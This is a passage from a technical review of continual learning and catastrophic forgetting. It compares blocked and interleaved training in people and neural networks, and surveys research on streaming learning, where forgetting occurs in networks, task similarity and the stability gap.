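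Carreira and colleagues trained a model on a continuous video stream using RMSprop, less frequent updates and video pretraining, and compared it with a standard setup trained on shuffled clips one at a time. On held-out video, the score for labelling objects one step ahead was 0.312 for the continuous stream and 0.302 for the shuffled clips. Training on shuffled clips in batches of 16 gave 0.398. When predicting head-camera video four steps ahead, the model trained on the continuous stream had a higher pixel error, 0.066 compared with 0.056.

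The two setups also differed in pretraining and optimizer, so the near tie does not mean that order had stopped mattering. In tests on labelling the current frame, the combined setup did best with shuffled clips. A replay buffer of 10,000 samples improved the score for labelling objects by only 2 per cent in the same 11 hours of computing time.

*Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients* (2025) modifies standard optimizers to use the part of each gradient that is perpendicular to earlier ones, so that near-identical frames do not keep moving the weights in the same direction. This improved sequential training for all three video-learning methods in the study. Gradient projection, described in the previous section, also uses perpendicular updates, but to protect old tasks rather than to remove redundancy within the stream.

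### Reinforcement learning without a buffer

A large buffer is impractical on a small device, and its contents go out of date when the world changes. Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, developed agents that learn from each step once and then discard it. Existing methods usually failed under this restriction, and the researchers called this problem the stream barrier.

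In a 2026 revision of their paper, Elsayed and colleagues compared methods on 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, such as making a simulated body walk. They scaled the scores so that 0 meant random behaviour and 1 meant the best result of any method compared. The table gives the median across tasks.

| Method | Atari games | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Classic streaming method | 0.148 | 0.003 |
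| Best standard method, storing only one step | under 0.001 | 0.072 |
| New streaming method | 0.975 | 0.519 |
| Standard method with normal storage | 0.662 | 1.000 |

The new agents used the same settings for all the Atari games and another group of settings for all the control tasks, while the other streaming methods were each given the best of 30 settings for each task. On Atari, the new agents beat DQN with its full buffer, but DQN is an old standard, and later agents with buffers play much better. On the control tasks, the new agents reached about half the score of conventional methods. This comparison is demanding because it uses the better of two conventional methods on each task.

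Elsayed and colleagues traced much of the failure to occasional updates that are far too large. In a batch, one extreme gradient is averaged with many others, but a streaming learner has to act on it alone. They measured how much of the error on an example a single update removes:

effective step = (error before − error after)/error before

In the single-weight example this is always 0.01. A value above 1 means the update overshot and the error changed sign. The 2024 agents estimated an upper limit on this value before every update, and shrank the whole update if the limit was too high. The limit involved a sum over all the weights, so each weight moved less in larger networks.

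The revised version controls each weight separately. If u is the proposed change to a weight, the optimizer keeps a slowly fading record v of the largest recent change and divides by it:

v = max(βv, |u|)

change to the weight = α × u/v

Since v is never smaller than |u|, no weight can move by more than α in one step. With β at 0.99995, the record takes about 13,900 steps to fade by half. RMSprop instead divides by a running average, which responds slowly to a sudden large gradient. With a common setting, a weight can move by up to 31.6 times α after a period of small gradients. RMSprop's lack of momentum helped with video but does not protect a learner from sudden large gradients.

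The 2024 version tested each ingredient by removing it from an agent that learned control tasks:

- Replacing the step-size control with a well-tuned Adam optimizer had the largest effect, and the agent stopped improving.
- The agent also stopped improving without normalization, which rescales observations and rewards to a standard range.
- Removing layer normalization, which keeps the activity in each layer on a similar scale, substantially reduced performance.
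- Starting with ordinary weights, instead of setting most of them to zero, only slowed learning. Elsayed and colleagues had chosen sparse weights to reduce interference between dissimilar inputs, much as French had tried to do in 1991.

None of these techniques shuffles the data, so the agents still learned from strongly correlated steps. Correlation alone therefore cannot explain why earlier streaming methods failed.

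The same approach worked on a sensor log from an electricity transformer, with one reading every 15 minutes for two years. The network learned from the readings in order, and its forecasts of oil temperature over roughly the next day came to match the true values closely. In the 2026 version, a microcontroller ran an agent that learned Pong with about 70 kilobytes of stored state. A buffer of a million frames at the same resolution would take about a gigabyte.

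Most of these tests used an environment that stayed the same. In one that changed, a simulated four-legged robot walked for 20 million steps on a floor whose friction switched between high and low every 2 million steps. The streaming agent recovered after the switches and kept improving over repeated visits to each floor. SAC, a conventional agent, did not match this with any buffer size from one step to a million. Even the largest buffer covered only half the time between switches, so by the end of each period it held data from only one floor.

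Elsayed and colleagues did not test buffers long enough to hold data from both floors. The streaming agent improved from one visit to the next, which suggests that it kept some of what it had learned, though the improvement may also come from more practice at walking.

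## 2018–2024: people who learn better from blocks

The remedies in the last two sections aim to make networks learn about as well from blocked or correlated data as from shuffled data. People sometimes learn better from blocks than from the same examples mixed together. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) gave people and networks the same pair of tasks. Training in blocks helped the people, but the networks forgot the first task.

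### The trees experiment

Players of an online gardening game saw a garden, either north or south, and then a picture of a tree, which they could plant or reject. The trees came in five levels of leafiness and five of branchiness. In one garden only leafiness determined how well a planted tree grew, and in the other only branchiness did. Players had to learn these rules from the points they won or lost after each choice. The same tree could be right for one garden and wrong for the other, so players had to use the garden as a context cue.

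Every player trained on 200 trials in each garden. One group finished all its trials in the first garden before starting the second. A second group switched gardens every 20 trials, a third switched every two trials, and a fourth saw the gardens in random order. All four groups then took the same 200-trial test, which used new trees, presented the gardens in random order and gave no feedback.

Flesch and colleagues analysed 176 people in this version, about 44 per group. Those who had trained in blocks of 200 did best, with an average score 0.47 standard deviations above that of the interleaved group (d = 0.47). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person trained in blocks of 200 did better than about 68 per cent of the interleaved group. The advantage over the group with blocks of two was larger (d = 0.80).

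The blocked group was also more accurate than the interleaved group on trials just after a change of garden (d = 0.43), even though it had seen only one such change in training and the interleaved group had practised them throughout.

Across this and three further versions, the researchers recruited 768 people and kept the 583 who got more than 55 per cent of the test right. This selection can distort comparisons of test scores, especially if one kind of training produces more failures. But it probably did not hide catastrophic forgetting. A player who remembered only the second garden's rule and used it everywhere would get up to 100 per cent in that garden and about 50 per cent in the other, for an average of up to about 75 per cent, well above the cut-off.

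### One boundary or two

The players' errors suggest why blocks helped. Picture the 25 kinds of tree on a square grid, with leafiness increasing upwards and branchiness increasing to the right. One garden's rule is a horizontal boundary between trees to plant and trees to reject, and the other's is a vertical boundary. A player who ignored the garden could instead use one diagonal boundary and plant any tree that was leafy and branchy enough overall. If leafy trees do well in one garden and branchy trees in the other, this compromise gives the right answer for 80 per cent of trees. (The calculation leaves out trees at the middle level of the relevant feature, which earn nothing either way.)

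Interleaved training pushed players towards this compromise. The irrelevant feature influenced their choices more than those of players trained in blocks of 200. Flesch and colleagues then fitted two models to each player's choices, one with a single boundary for both gardens and one with a separate boundary for each. The table gives the estimated probability that the two-boundary model was more common in each group.

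| Training | Rules that use one feature | Diagonal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 200 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Blocks of 20 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Blocks of 2 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Interleaved | 0.65 | 0.17 |

With the original rules, even in the interleaved group, more players probably used two boundaries than one, so many of them had at least partly separated the gardens. Players trained in blocks of 200 placed their boundaries more accurately. The groups did not differ in how often they made random errors, and a model in which players sometimes mixed up the two rules did not explain the data.

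The last column comes from a version with 166 other people, in which the researchers rotated both boundaries by 45 degrees. One garden's rule then depended on the sum of leafiness and branchiness, and the other's on the difference. Such rules are hard to put into words. Test accuracy no longer differed between the groups. Blocks of 200 still led to more accurate boundaries than interleaving, but players trained in these blocks made more random errors, which cancelled the gain. Flesch and colleagues could not explain the extra errors. Players forgot the first garden no more than those who had learned the original rules.

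The advantage of blocks also depended on how people saw the trees beforehand. In a third version, 138 people first arranged pictures of trees on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. Blocks most helped people whose arrangements already separated leafiness from branchiness. In a fourth version, with diagonal rules, people who made such arrangements did better overall but gained nothing extra from blocks.

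### The same task for a network

Flesch and colleagues also trained convolutional networks, a standard type for recognising images, on pictures of the trees pasted onto the gardens. They trained each network on 10,000 trees per garden, 50 times as many as a person saw, and updated its weights after each tree.

With interleaved training, the networks soon reached near-perfect accuracy in both gardens. With blocked training, they mastered the first garden, then fell to chance on it while learning the second. A network that applied the second garden's rule in the first would score at chance, because leafiness and branchiness varied independently. The hidden representations fit this explanation. In the early layers, images with similar pixels produced similar activity, while in the deeper layers, similarity depended on the rule the network had learned last.

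The garden was visible in every image, but as with McLaren's word lists, the network could solve each block without using the cue.

The results from the arranging task suggested that people did well partly because they already had a useful representation of trees. To give a network something similar, the researchers trained a separate network to compress pictures of trees into the activity of two units and then reconstruct them. The training data included no gardens or labels. One direction in the two units' activity came to represent leafiness and another branchiness. The researchers then used this network's early layers, with their weights frozen, as the first stage of a network that learned the two gardens.

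After blocked training, the pretrained networks remembered more of the first garden than ordinary networks did, but they still forgot part of it. The benefit was larger for rules that used one feature than for diagonal rules. Pretraining may not account for the whole benefit, because freezing the early layers also left fewer weights that could change during training on the second garden. Pretraining only made blocks less harmful to the networks, whereas people learned better from blocks than from interleaving.

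### Blocking categories instead of tasks

The trees experiment blocked tasks, so each block kept one rule but contained both trees to plant and trees to reject. Most studies of example order in human learning instead block categories within a single task, so all the examples in a block have the same label. For a network, this is like class-incremental learning, where plain sequential training left it able to recognise only the newest classes.

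Much of this research favours interleaving. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* notes that varied training helps people learn sports, foreign languages and mathematics, but that teachers still usually teach in blocks, with French and Spanish, for example, in separate lessons.

In a well-known study, *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people six landscapes by each of 12 artists. For half the artists, all six paintings came in a row, and for the other half they were mixed with paintings by others. People were better at identifying new paintings by the artists whose work they had seen interleaved. Kornell and Bjork had expected blocks to help, because seeing an artist's paintings together should make it easier to notice what they have in common.

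One explanation is that interleaving puts paintings by different artists next to each other, which makes the differences between them easier to see. To test such explanations, Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, combined 59 studies with 8,466 participants. Interleaving had an average advantage of 0.42, on a scale that reads like d. An adjustment for studies that may have gone unpublished reduced this to 0.29. The average also covers large differences between materials:

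- **Paintings:** interleaving was better by 0.67.
- **Photographs of natural things:** interleaving was better by 0.35.
- **Mathematical problems:** interleaving was better by 0.34.
- **Explanatory texts:** the studies showed no clear difference.
- **Words:** blocks were better by 0.39. These studies included pronunciation rules and concepts that people had to infer from examples, such as things that can fly.

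The advantage of interleaving also depended on timing. In studies that varied the gap between examples, it was 0.73 when one example followed another immediately, but only 0.22, and not statistically significant, when there was a pause between them. This supports the idea that people benefit from comparing neighbouring examples. A pause makes no difference to a network trained by gradient descent, because its weights do not change during the pause. At least part of the benefit of interleaving for people therefore has a different cause from its benefit for networks.

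Brunmair and Richter also found that interleaving helped more when the categories resembled each other, as the comparison account predicts. In their meta-analysis, interleaving also had a larger advantage when the members of a category looked very different from one another, although this effect shrank once they accounted for the type of material. This second finding is harder to explain, because if blocks help people notice what the members of a category share, they should be most useful when those members look very different.

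Individual experiments have not settled whether people learn better from blocks. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* (Little and Nepangue, 2025) describes a study of artificial blobs in which one segment of the outline determined the category. People learned better from interleaving when the blobs otherwise looked alike, and from blocks when the blobs varied widely. A later study with the same kind of blobs did not find the advantage for blocks.

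### Rules that people can put into words

The better order can change while the similarities stay the same, so similarity cannot be the only factor. In *Optimal sequencing during category learning* (2016), Noh, Yan and colleagues showed people 64 lines that differed in length and angle and belonged to four categories. For some people, a simple rule such as "short and steep" defined each category. For others, the researchers rotated the category boundaries by 45 degrees, which kept the categories equally far apart but left no simple rule to find.

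Each line appeared once, with its label, for 3.5 seconds. People in the blocked condition saw all 16 lines from one category before any from the next. A second experiment added an irrelevant ellipse to each picture. The table shows the percentage of lines that people classified correctly afterwards. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Categories | Experiment | Blocked | Interleaved | Effect size (d) |
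|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1 | 55 | 46 | 0.47 |
| Simple rule | 2 | 44 | 38 | 0.43 |
| No simple rule | 1 | 55 | 61 | 0.33 |
| No simple rule | 2 | 42 | 47 | 0.38 |

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, cite the two effects from the first experiment, 0.47 for blocks and 0.33 for interleaving, as evidence that people learn in two different ways. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.055 and p = 0.20), but the effect of order did depend on the kind of category (p = 0.022), and the second experiment repeated the pattern. When Noh and colleagues pooled their data, including a pilot study, blocks had an advantage of 7 percentage points for simple rules. Interleaving had an advantage of 5 points for the other categories, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 10.

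The effect of 0.47 equals the one in the trees experiment by coincidence. Blocks helped with simple rules in both experiments, but only Noh and colleagues found an advantage for interleaving when there was no simple rule. In the trees experiment, the order made no difference to accuracy when the rules were diagonal.

Noh and colleagues argue that blocks let people test one rule at a time without having to remember several. But in their pilot study, one group saw the categories mixed together with the irrelevant features in blocks. This group did about as well as people who studied one category at a time, which suggests that part of the benefit may come from learning which features to ignore.

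The learner's goal can matter as much as the material. In Little and Nepangue's experiments, everyone studied the same 16 invented words, which belonged to four categories determined by their last letter. Words ending in "t" were plants, for example, and those ending in "k" were tools. The researchers told some people to look for a rule and others to memorize the words.

The test used altered words that separated the two strategies. "Quitinock" looks like "quitinoct", which was a plant, but its last letter makes it a tool. Among people told to find a rule, those who had studied in blocks classified more words by the last letter. Among people told to memorize, those who had studied in interleaved order classified more words by resemblance. The pattern persisted about 48 hours later. But the instructions changed people's strategies only modestly. In the first experiment, the two instruction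 groups did not differ significantly in how much they reported looking for a rule.

### Combining two rules

Blocks can also help people apply what they have learned to new cases. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) asked people to drag a pirate to the position indicated by a coloured shape. In one layout, colour determined the horizontal position and shape the vertical one, so a person who worked out both rules could place all 25 combinations of five colours and five shapes.

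In each of 14 rounds, people practised with feedback on the nine combinations that made up one row and one column of the layout, then placed the other 16 without feedback. In the blocked condition, they saw the row and then the column, or the reverse; in the interleaved condition, they saw the same nine in random order. The researchers counted a person as generalizing if their answers on the untrained combinations in the second half of the experiment fitted the correct positions better than random placement did.

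After blocked training, 47 of 58 people generalized (81 per cent), compared with 36 of 60 after interleaving (60 per cent). The result was weaker in a second layout, where one feature set the distance from the centre and the other set the direction. In that layout, 57 of 62 people generalized after blocked training and 48 of 60 after interleaving. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06), although a finer measure of accuracy also favoured blocks. Dekker and colleagues excluded people for poor performance in training, not at test, which avoids the problem in the trees experiment.

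Along a row, only one feature changes, so a person can see what that feature does. A separate experiment supports this explanation. When people practised combinations on the diagonals of the first layout, where colour and shape changed together, only 21 of 61 generalized, compared with about three quarters of those who practised a row and a column.

The blocks in this study were at most five trials long and recurred in every round, so the result mainly concerns how people discover rules and provides little evidence about long-term retention. Standard networks given the same practice learned the trained combinations but rarely generalized in either order. In the first layout, one of 58 networks generalized after blocked practice and none of 60 did after interleaved practice.

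### Predicting what happens next in a story

In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, Beukers, Collin and colleagues (2024) found a much larger advantage for blocked training in a task with longer blocks. People read 200 short stories, one sentence at a time, and repeatedly predicted which of two events would come next. Each story took place in a café or a brew house. The same events occurred in both, but in a different order, so an event that led to one outcome in the café led to another in the brew house, and nobody told the readers that the setting mattered.

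In the blocked condition, the setting changed every 40 stories, and in the interleaved condition it changed with every story. After 160 stories, both groups read 40 more with the settings in random order. In these last stories, the blocked group predicted 88 per cent of events correctly and the interleaved group 59 per cent; guessing would score 50 per cent. In a preregistered replication, the figures were 90 and 65 per cent.

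These figures exclude people who failed attention checks, about a third of the first sample and more than half of the second. With everyone included, blocks were still clearly better, but the gap shrank from 29 to about 21 percentage points in the first sample and from 26 to about 14 in the second. People in the blocked group returned to each setting once during training, so they had more chance to relearn what they had forgotten than the players who switched gardens only once.

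Beukers and colleagues tested whether the interleaved readers had overlooked the setting by telling another interleaved group to pay attention to it and printing it in bold in every sentence. This group reached 68 per cent, still well below the blocked group. The interleaved average also combined some readers who learned to predict nearly everything with many who stayed close to chance.

The advantage appeared again in three groups who watched animated films of invented wedding rituals, whose order depended on which island the couple came from. Blocked viewers saw 12 weddings from one island and then 12 from the other, and everyone saw a mixture of both the next day. Effect sizes ranged from 0.38 to 1.06. In the two groups where viewers could choose among six rituals, the interleaved viewers' wrong answers tended to be the ritual that came at the same point in the other island's weddings.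 These viewers had learned which rituals belonged to each stage but had not reliably connected them with the islands.

An LSTM trained on the same kinds of sequence showed the opposite pattern. It made the right predictions for both settings after interleaving, but after blocks it applied the order it had learned most recently to both, even though each sequence began with the setting.

In a further experiment, Beukers and colleagues combined blocked and interleaved training. People learned better when the blocks came early than when they came later.

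## 2019–2023: where forgetting occurs and what makes it worse

After blocked training, the networks in the trees and story experiments failed on what they had learned first, but researchers could not tell from low accuracy alone what had changed inside the networks. In 1991, French had attributed forgetting to overlapping hidden representations, based on networks with eight hidden units. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers examined much larger networks layer by layer and worked out how forgetting depends on how similar two tasks are and how often each task returns.

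### Changes near the output

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained networks of three standard designs on five classes of small colour photographs and then on five other classes. The two tasks shared every layer except the output layer. They recorded each layer's activity on the same images before and after the second task, and compared the recordings using a score that is 1 if the images keep the same pattern of similarities to one another and falls towards 0 as that pattern changes. Layers near the input scored close to 1, and layers near the output scored much lower.

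A change in activity may not cause forgetting, so Ramasesh and colleagues also intervened on the weights. Freezing the first few layers during the second task barely affected how well the network learned it. After training on the second task, they reset some layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored far more accuracy on the first task than resetting those nearest the input. EWC and replay, which both reduced forgetting, mainly stabilized the layers nearest the output.

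Part of the forgetting seems to come from the new output layer, whose random starting weights send misleading errors back into the shared layers. When the researchers trained only the new output layer for up to five passes before training the rest, the networks forgot less and learned the second task about as well.

The later layers also changed most when both tasks shared one output layer and only the images differed, for example when the label "small mammals" went from hamsters and mice to shrews and squirrels. But all these tasks used photographs of everyday things, so early layers that detect edges and colours could probably serve both tasks. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiments, where each task rearranged the pixels differently, the networks' early layers used different weights for each task. Where forgetting occurs therefore depends on which features the tasks share.

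### What a new readout recovers

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that ordinary accuracy can exaggerate how much a network has lost. They give the example of shuffling the units in a network's last hidden layer without rewiring the output weights to match. Accuracy collapses, although the hidden layer still contains exactly the same information.

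They instead use a linear readout, which means freezing the network, training a new output layer on labelled examples of the old task, and testing it on other examples of that task. If the new layer does well, the hidden representation still separates the old classes. They did this for each block of layers in one of the networks that Ramasesh and colleagues had studied. The table shows the earlier similarity scores and the new readouts' percentage accuracy on the first task.

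| Block, from input to output | Similarity before and after task B | Readout before task B | Readout after task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 80.1 | 79.0 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 85.8 | 80.1 |

The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85 to 64 per cent, but a new readout from the last block reached 80 per cent. The similarity score and the readout both show the largest change near the output. They give different estimates of its severity because the similarity score falls with almost any reorganization of the activity, while the readout's accuracy falls only if the classes become harder to separate.

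The gap was wider in a sequence of ten tasks with ten classes each. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2 to 20.8 per cent, and a new readout brought it back to 64.8 per cent. With replay of five stored images per class, first-task accuracy ended at 52.1 per cent, or 74.2 per cent with a new readout. Replay therefore improved first-task accuracy by 31 points, but by only 9 when measured with a new readout.

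A good readout shows that information about the old classes is present, but not that the network remembered it from the first task. The readout learns from labelled old examples, and it can use features that the network acquired during the second task or had from the start. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by training readouts on networks with random weights, using activity from all layers. These readouts reached 42 to 54 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Readouts from networks that had forgotten the first task reached 76 to 80 per cent, so training had contributed a good deal. A stricter control would be a network trained only on the second task, since training on any photographs might produce features that help with the first.

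*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) illustrates why the accuracy of a new readout cannot be a measure of memory alone. A network's accuracy on its first task had fallen to zero, and a new output layer restored it to 41.5 per cent, about three quarters of the original 54.8. But readouts from two of its early layers reached 66.9 and 66.2 per cent, above the original accuracy.

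Other recent work supports the view that much of the loss is near the output but some information does disappear. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) corrected readouts trained before a new task by linearly transforming the changed representation. This restored most of the lost accuracy, but restored all of it for only one of the training methods tested. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of deliberate attempts to make networks forget a class, likewise treats linear readouts as a useful but incomplete check.

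*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) found that a small replay buffer is enough to keep old classes separable in the hidden layers, but the output layer needs a much larger buffer to keep classifying them correctly. The difference was largest when tasks shared an output layer. This fits the earlier finding that networks in class-incremental learning stop predicting old classes even when other methods protect their weights. Pretrained networks lost almost none of their useful features.

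### Why intermediate similarity can be worst

Ramasesh and colleagues expressed French's account, in which forgetting depends on both overlap and output error, as a formula for a network whose hidden layers stay fixed while its output weights learn. One update on a set of new examples changes the output for an old input x as follows:

change in output for x = −η × the sum, over new examples x′, of (h(x)·h(x′)) × error on x′

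Here h(x) is the hidden representation of x, and the error is the output minus its target. The old outputs stay the same if the tasks have perpendicular representations. If the tasks are identical, their representations overlap completely, but the network has almost no error left to correct. Forgetting requires both overlap and error, so it can peak when the representations partly overlap.

To test this, the researchers trained on one task, then on a second task made by blending the first task's images and labels with those of a dissimilar task. Forgetting was greatest for an intermediate blend.

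Similarity also depends on what the network has already learned to distinguish. A network first trained to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less when it next learned two more objects than when it learned two animals. But when a network had first learned two animals and two objects together, learning new animals harmed the old animal classes more than the old object classes. Training had not required the first network to represent animals and objects differently, so even its representations of animals overlapped with those of the objects it had learned. The second network had separated the two groups, which protected each from changes to the other.

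The formula describes **lazy learning**, in which training mostly changes the output weights and barely changes the hidden representation. In **rich learning**, training reshapes the hidden representation to fit the task. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) moves a network between these regimes by scaling all its starting weights by the same factor. Large starting weights make learning lazy because tiny changes to them are enough to alter the output, while small ones make it rich because they have to grow and reorganize before the network can produce the right answers.

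*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) studies task similarity in rich learning. Each task is defined by a small fixed network, called a teacher, that receives random numbers as input. Another network, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The researchers can set the similarity of two tasks exactly by choosing the teachers' weights.

In their simplest case, each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, enough to copy both. The researchers measured task similarity as the cosine of the angle between the teachers' input weights, which is 0 if the weights are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. The student learned from the first teacher for a million steps and then from the second. It kept separate output weights for each teacher so that the researchers could keep testing it on both tasks.

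The student forgot most when the teachers were moderately similar, and little when they were perpendicular or identical. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can easily separate perpendicular teachers by giving each its own hidden unit, and that partial similarity makes this harder. If the teachers are partly similar, a unit that has learned the first already partly fits the second, so training probably pulls it away from the first instead of using the spare unit.

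Similarity also had mixed effects on transfer. At first, students improved faster on the second teacher when it was more like the first. But students with similar teachers then plateaued at a moderate error, while those with nearly perpendicular teachers eventually learned the second almost perfectly.

Two tasks can be similar in the features they need or in how they use those features. Telling odd digits from even ones and telling digits up to 4 from larger ones could rely on the same image features with different output weights. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same output weights. Lee and colleagues varied both kinds of similarity in larger simulated networks. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two kinds were about equal. Tasks with different features and the same output weights did best when the damage was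 greatest, but identical tasks did best after long training.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) compared the lazy and feature-learning regimes. Networks that changed their features more also forgot more, though forgetting hardly varied below a certain level of feature learning. Lazy networks are more stable, but they have to solve every task with roughly the features they started with.

Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate task similarity. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant effect of task similarity on its own. The effect depended on task complexity, and at some levels of complexity, moderately similar tasks led to fewer episodes of severe forgetting. Task similarity also affects which situations a reinforcement learning agent encounters, so a theory based on fixed data may not apply.

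### Repeated blocks as projections

Evron and colleagues' theory of linear models applies to lazy networks, because a network with fixed features is a linear model of those features. Training on a block until it is fully learned moves the weights to the nearest solution of its task, which is a perpendicular projection onto the set of solutions. If some combination of weights solves every task, each projection brings the network closer to that combination or leaves the distance unchanged, even when it increases the error on an old task.

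Take two lines of solutions like those in the first section's two-weight example, but let them cross at any angle θ. Suppose that a block of A leaves the weights on A's line at a distance of 1 from the crossing. A block of B projects them onto B's line, at a distance of cos θ from the crossing. From there, the distance back to A's line is:

cos θ × sin θ

If θ is small, the lines almost coincide, so a point on B's line nearly solves A as well. If θ is close to 90 degrees, the projection lands almost exactly where the lines cross, which is a solution to both tasks. The product is largest at 45 degrees, so forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity even though the features don't change. The peak in lazy networks therefore has a different cause from the one Lee and colleagues propose for rich networks.

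Each further cycle of A and B multiplies the distance by cos²θ. In the two-weight example, the angle θ is 45 degrees and cos²θ is ½, so A's error halved with every round. The table shows the distance from A's solutions just after a block of B.

| Angle between the tasks | After 1 cycle | After 10 cycles | After 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 0.070 | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| 10° | 0.171 | 0.130 | 0.008 |
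| 45° | 0.500 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 80° | 0.171 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

As the training cycle repeats, the angle between tasks that causes the most forgetting falls from 45 degrees after one cycle to about 13 degrees after ten and about 4 degrees after a hundred. Very similar tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each block also makes little progress towards the joint solution. In 2020, Thang Doan and colleagues had concluded from a study of lazy networks that greater similarity leads to more forgetting. Evron and colleagues show that this can be true after many cycles but not after one.

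For longer sequences, the theory gives different results depending on whether tasks repeat. Evron and colleagues construct a series of tasks, each seen once, after which a model has forgotten almost everything. Neighbouring tasks are so similar that each block barely moves the weights towards the joint solution, while the last task is nearly perpendicular to most of the earlier ones. If T tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, average forgetting after k blocks is at most T²/√k, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If the next task is chosen at random, expected forgetting is at most 9d/k, where d is the number of weights, regardless of the number of tasks. Both limits approach zero as training continues.

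These guarantees require a joint solution and fixed features. In Störk's 2026 analysis, the curvature of the old task's loss gives the exact amount of forgetting when features are fixed. In deep networks whose features also changed, the correlation between this prediction and the actual forgetting fell to about 0.4. The formula becomes exact again if it uses the curvature averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. That average can be computed only once the new weights are known, so this version is more useful for explaining forgetting than for predicting it.

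### Networks that forget less with practice

Experiments on deep networks agree with the theory's main prediction that forgetting declines when tasks return. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught a network to answer ten yes-or-no questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as whether the picture contains a red object. They introduced the questions one at a time, and an input to the network identified which question to answer. At each stage, they drew half the training examples from the new question and half from the earlier ones, and trained the network until it reached 95 per cent accuracy on every question introduced so far.

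Since this schedule mixes old and new tasks, it could hide forgetting. Davidson and Mozer therefore copied the network at the start of each stage and trained the copy on the new question alone. The copies forgot the first question quickly if the network had been trained on it in only one stage, and much more slowly after nine stages of training on it.

The network also knew more questions by the later stages, so practice was not the only cause. From the third question onwards, the later a question came, the more slowly the network forgot it, even when it had practised that question only once. The second question was an exception to the general improvement, because it interfered strongly with the first and the network learned it more slowly than the first. Experiments with only two tasks, which are common in this field, may therefore give too pessimistic a picture of longer sequences.

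In *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving*, Mayo, Scott and colleagues (2023) split ten classes of photographs into two tasks with separate outputs. They trained a network on the tasks in alternating blocks, without mixing the two, and switched before it had fully learned either. Blocks lasted from one to fifteen passes through a task's data, depending on the run.

Longer blocks caused more forgetting of the other task, as expected. But the network regained its previous accuracy much faster than it had first reached it, and this recovery sped up as training went on. Hetherington and Seidenberg found the same effect, called savings, in 1989. As in their addition network, some of the speed may come from generally better features rather than memory of the particular classes.

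Mayo and co-authors asked colleagues whether a network could ever fully learn both tasks this way, and opinion split about evenly. The network did learn both when trained in blocks of fifteen passes, and its accuracy on new images kept improving. This took more than twice as much training as learning either task alone. When the researchers instead finished training the network on one task before starting the other, it forgot the first catastrophically.

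They suggest two reasons why alternation works. First, as the error on each task falls, a block changes the weights less and so does less damage to the other task. Second, weights that the two tasks push in opposite directions change little overall, while those that serve both tasks, or only one, keep developing. The network therefore comes to rely on weights that do not cause conflict, although it is not explicitly trained to keep the tasks apart.

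### The drop after each switch

Even after long practice, the networks in Mayo and colleagues' experiment lost some accuracy whenever the task changed, then quickly recovered. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) found the same drop in networks that used replay. Earlier researchers had mostly missed it because they tested only at the end of each task. De Lange and colleagues tested after every update and named the temporary drop the stability gap.

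In one experiment, a network with replay learned 100 image classes in 20 tasks. Its final accuracy averaged 32.9 per cent across all tasks, but its lowest accuracy on each old task during training averaged only 0.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. Testing only every thousand updates gave a minimum of 3.6 per cent, because it missed the deepest part of each drop.

The drop grew as tasks became less alike. In a sequence of three rotated-digit tasks, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by 6.6 points. The lowest accuracy on old tasks fell further, from 94.3 to 69.2 per cent. This is consistent with forgetting peaking at intermediate similarity, because even the most different of these tasks shared the same ten labels and output weights.

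De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to the size of the gradients. A learned task's gradient is close to zero, so even with replay, the new task almost entirely determines the first updates after a switch. The stored examples pull the weights back only after those updates have harmed performance on the old tasks, so replay works partly by restoring lost performance. The same applies to EWC, whose penalty has no effect until the weights have moved.

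The explanation fits gradient episodic memory (GEM) less well. GEM corrects conflicting updates much as A-GEM does, so it should prevent the damage from the first step, but its drop on handwritten digits was larger than that of ordinary replay.

In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) gave agents unlimited access to old tasks. The agents learned to balance a pole in three tasks that differed only in how they encoded the pole's position and motion. After each switch, the agents trained on every task so far in equal proportions. All four learning algorithms still showed a sharp drop on old tasks after at least one switch, followed by partial or full recovery, so a small buffer was not the cause of the drop.

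The drop was also avoidable in principle. Pusch and colleagues took the weights from the end of successive tasks and tested agents with weights on the straight line between them. For two of the four algorithms, these agents did about as well on the first task as those at either end. But the trained agents had passed through much worse weights between these endpoints, so the path that training took caused the drop.

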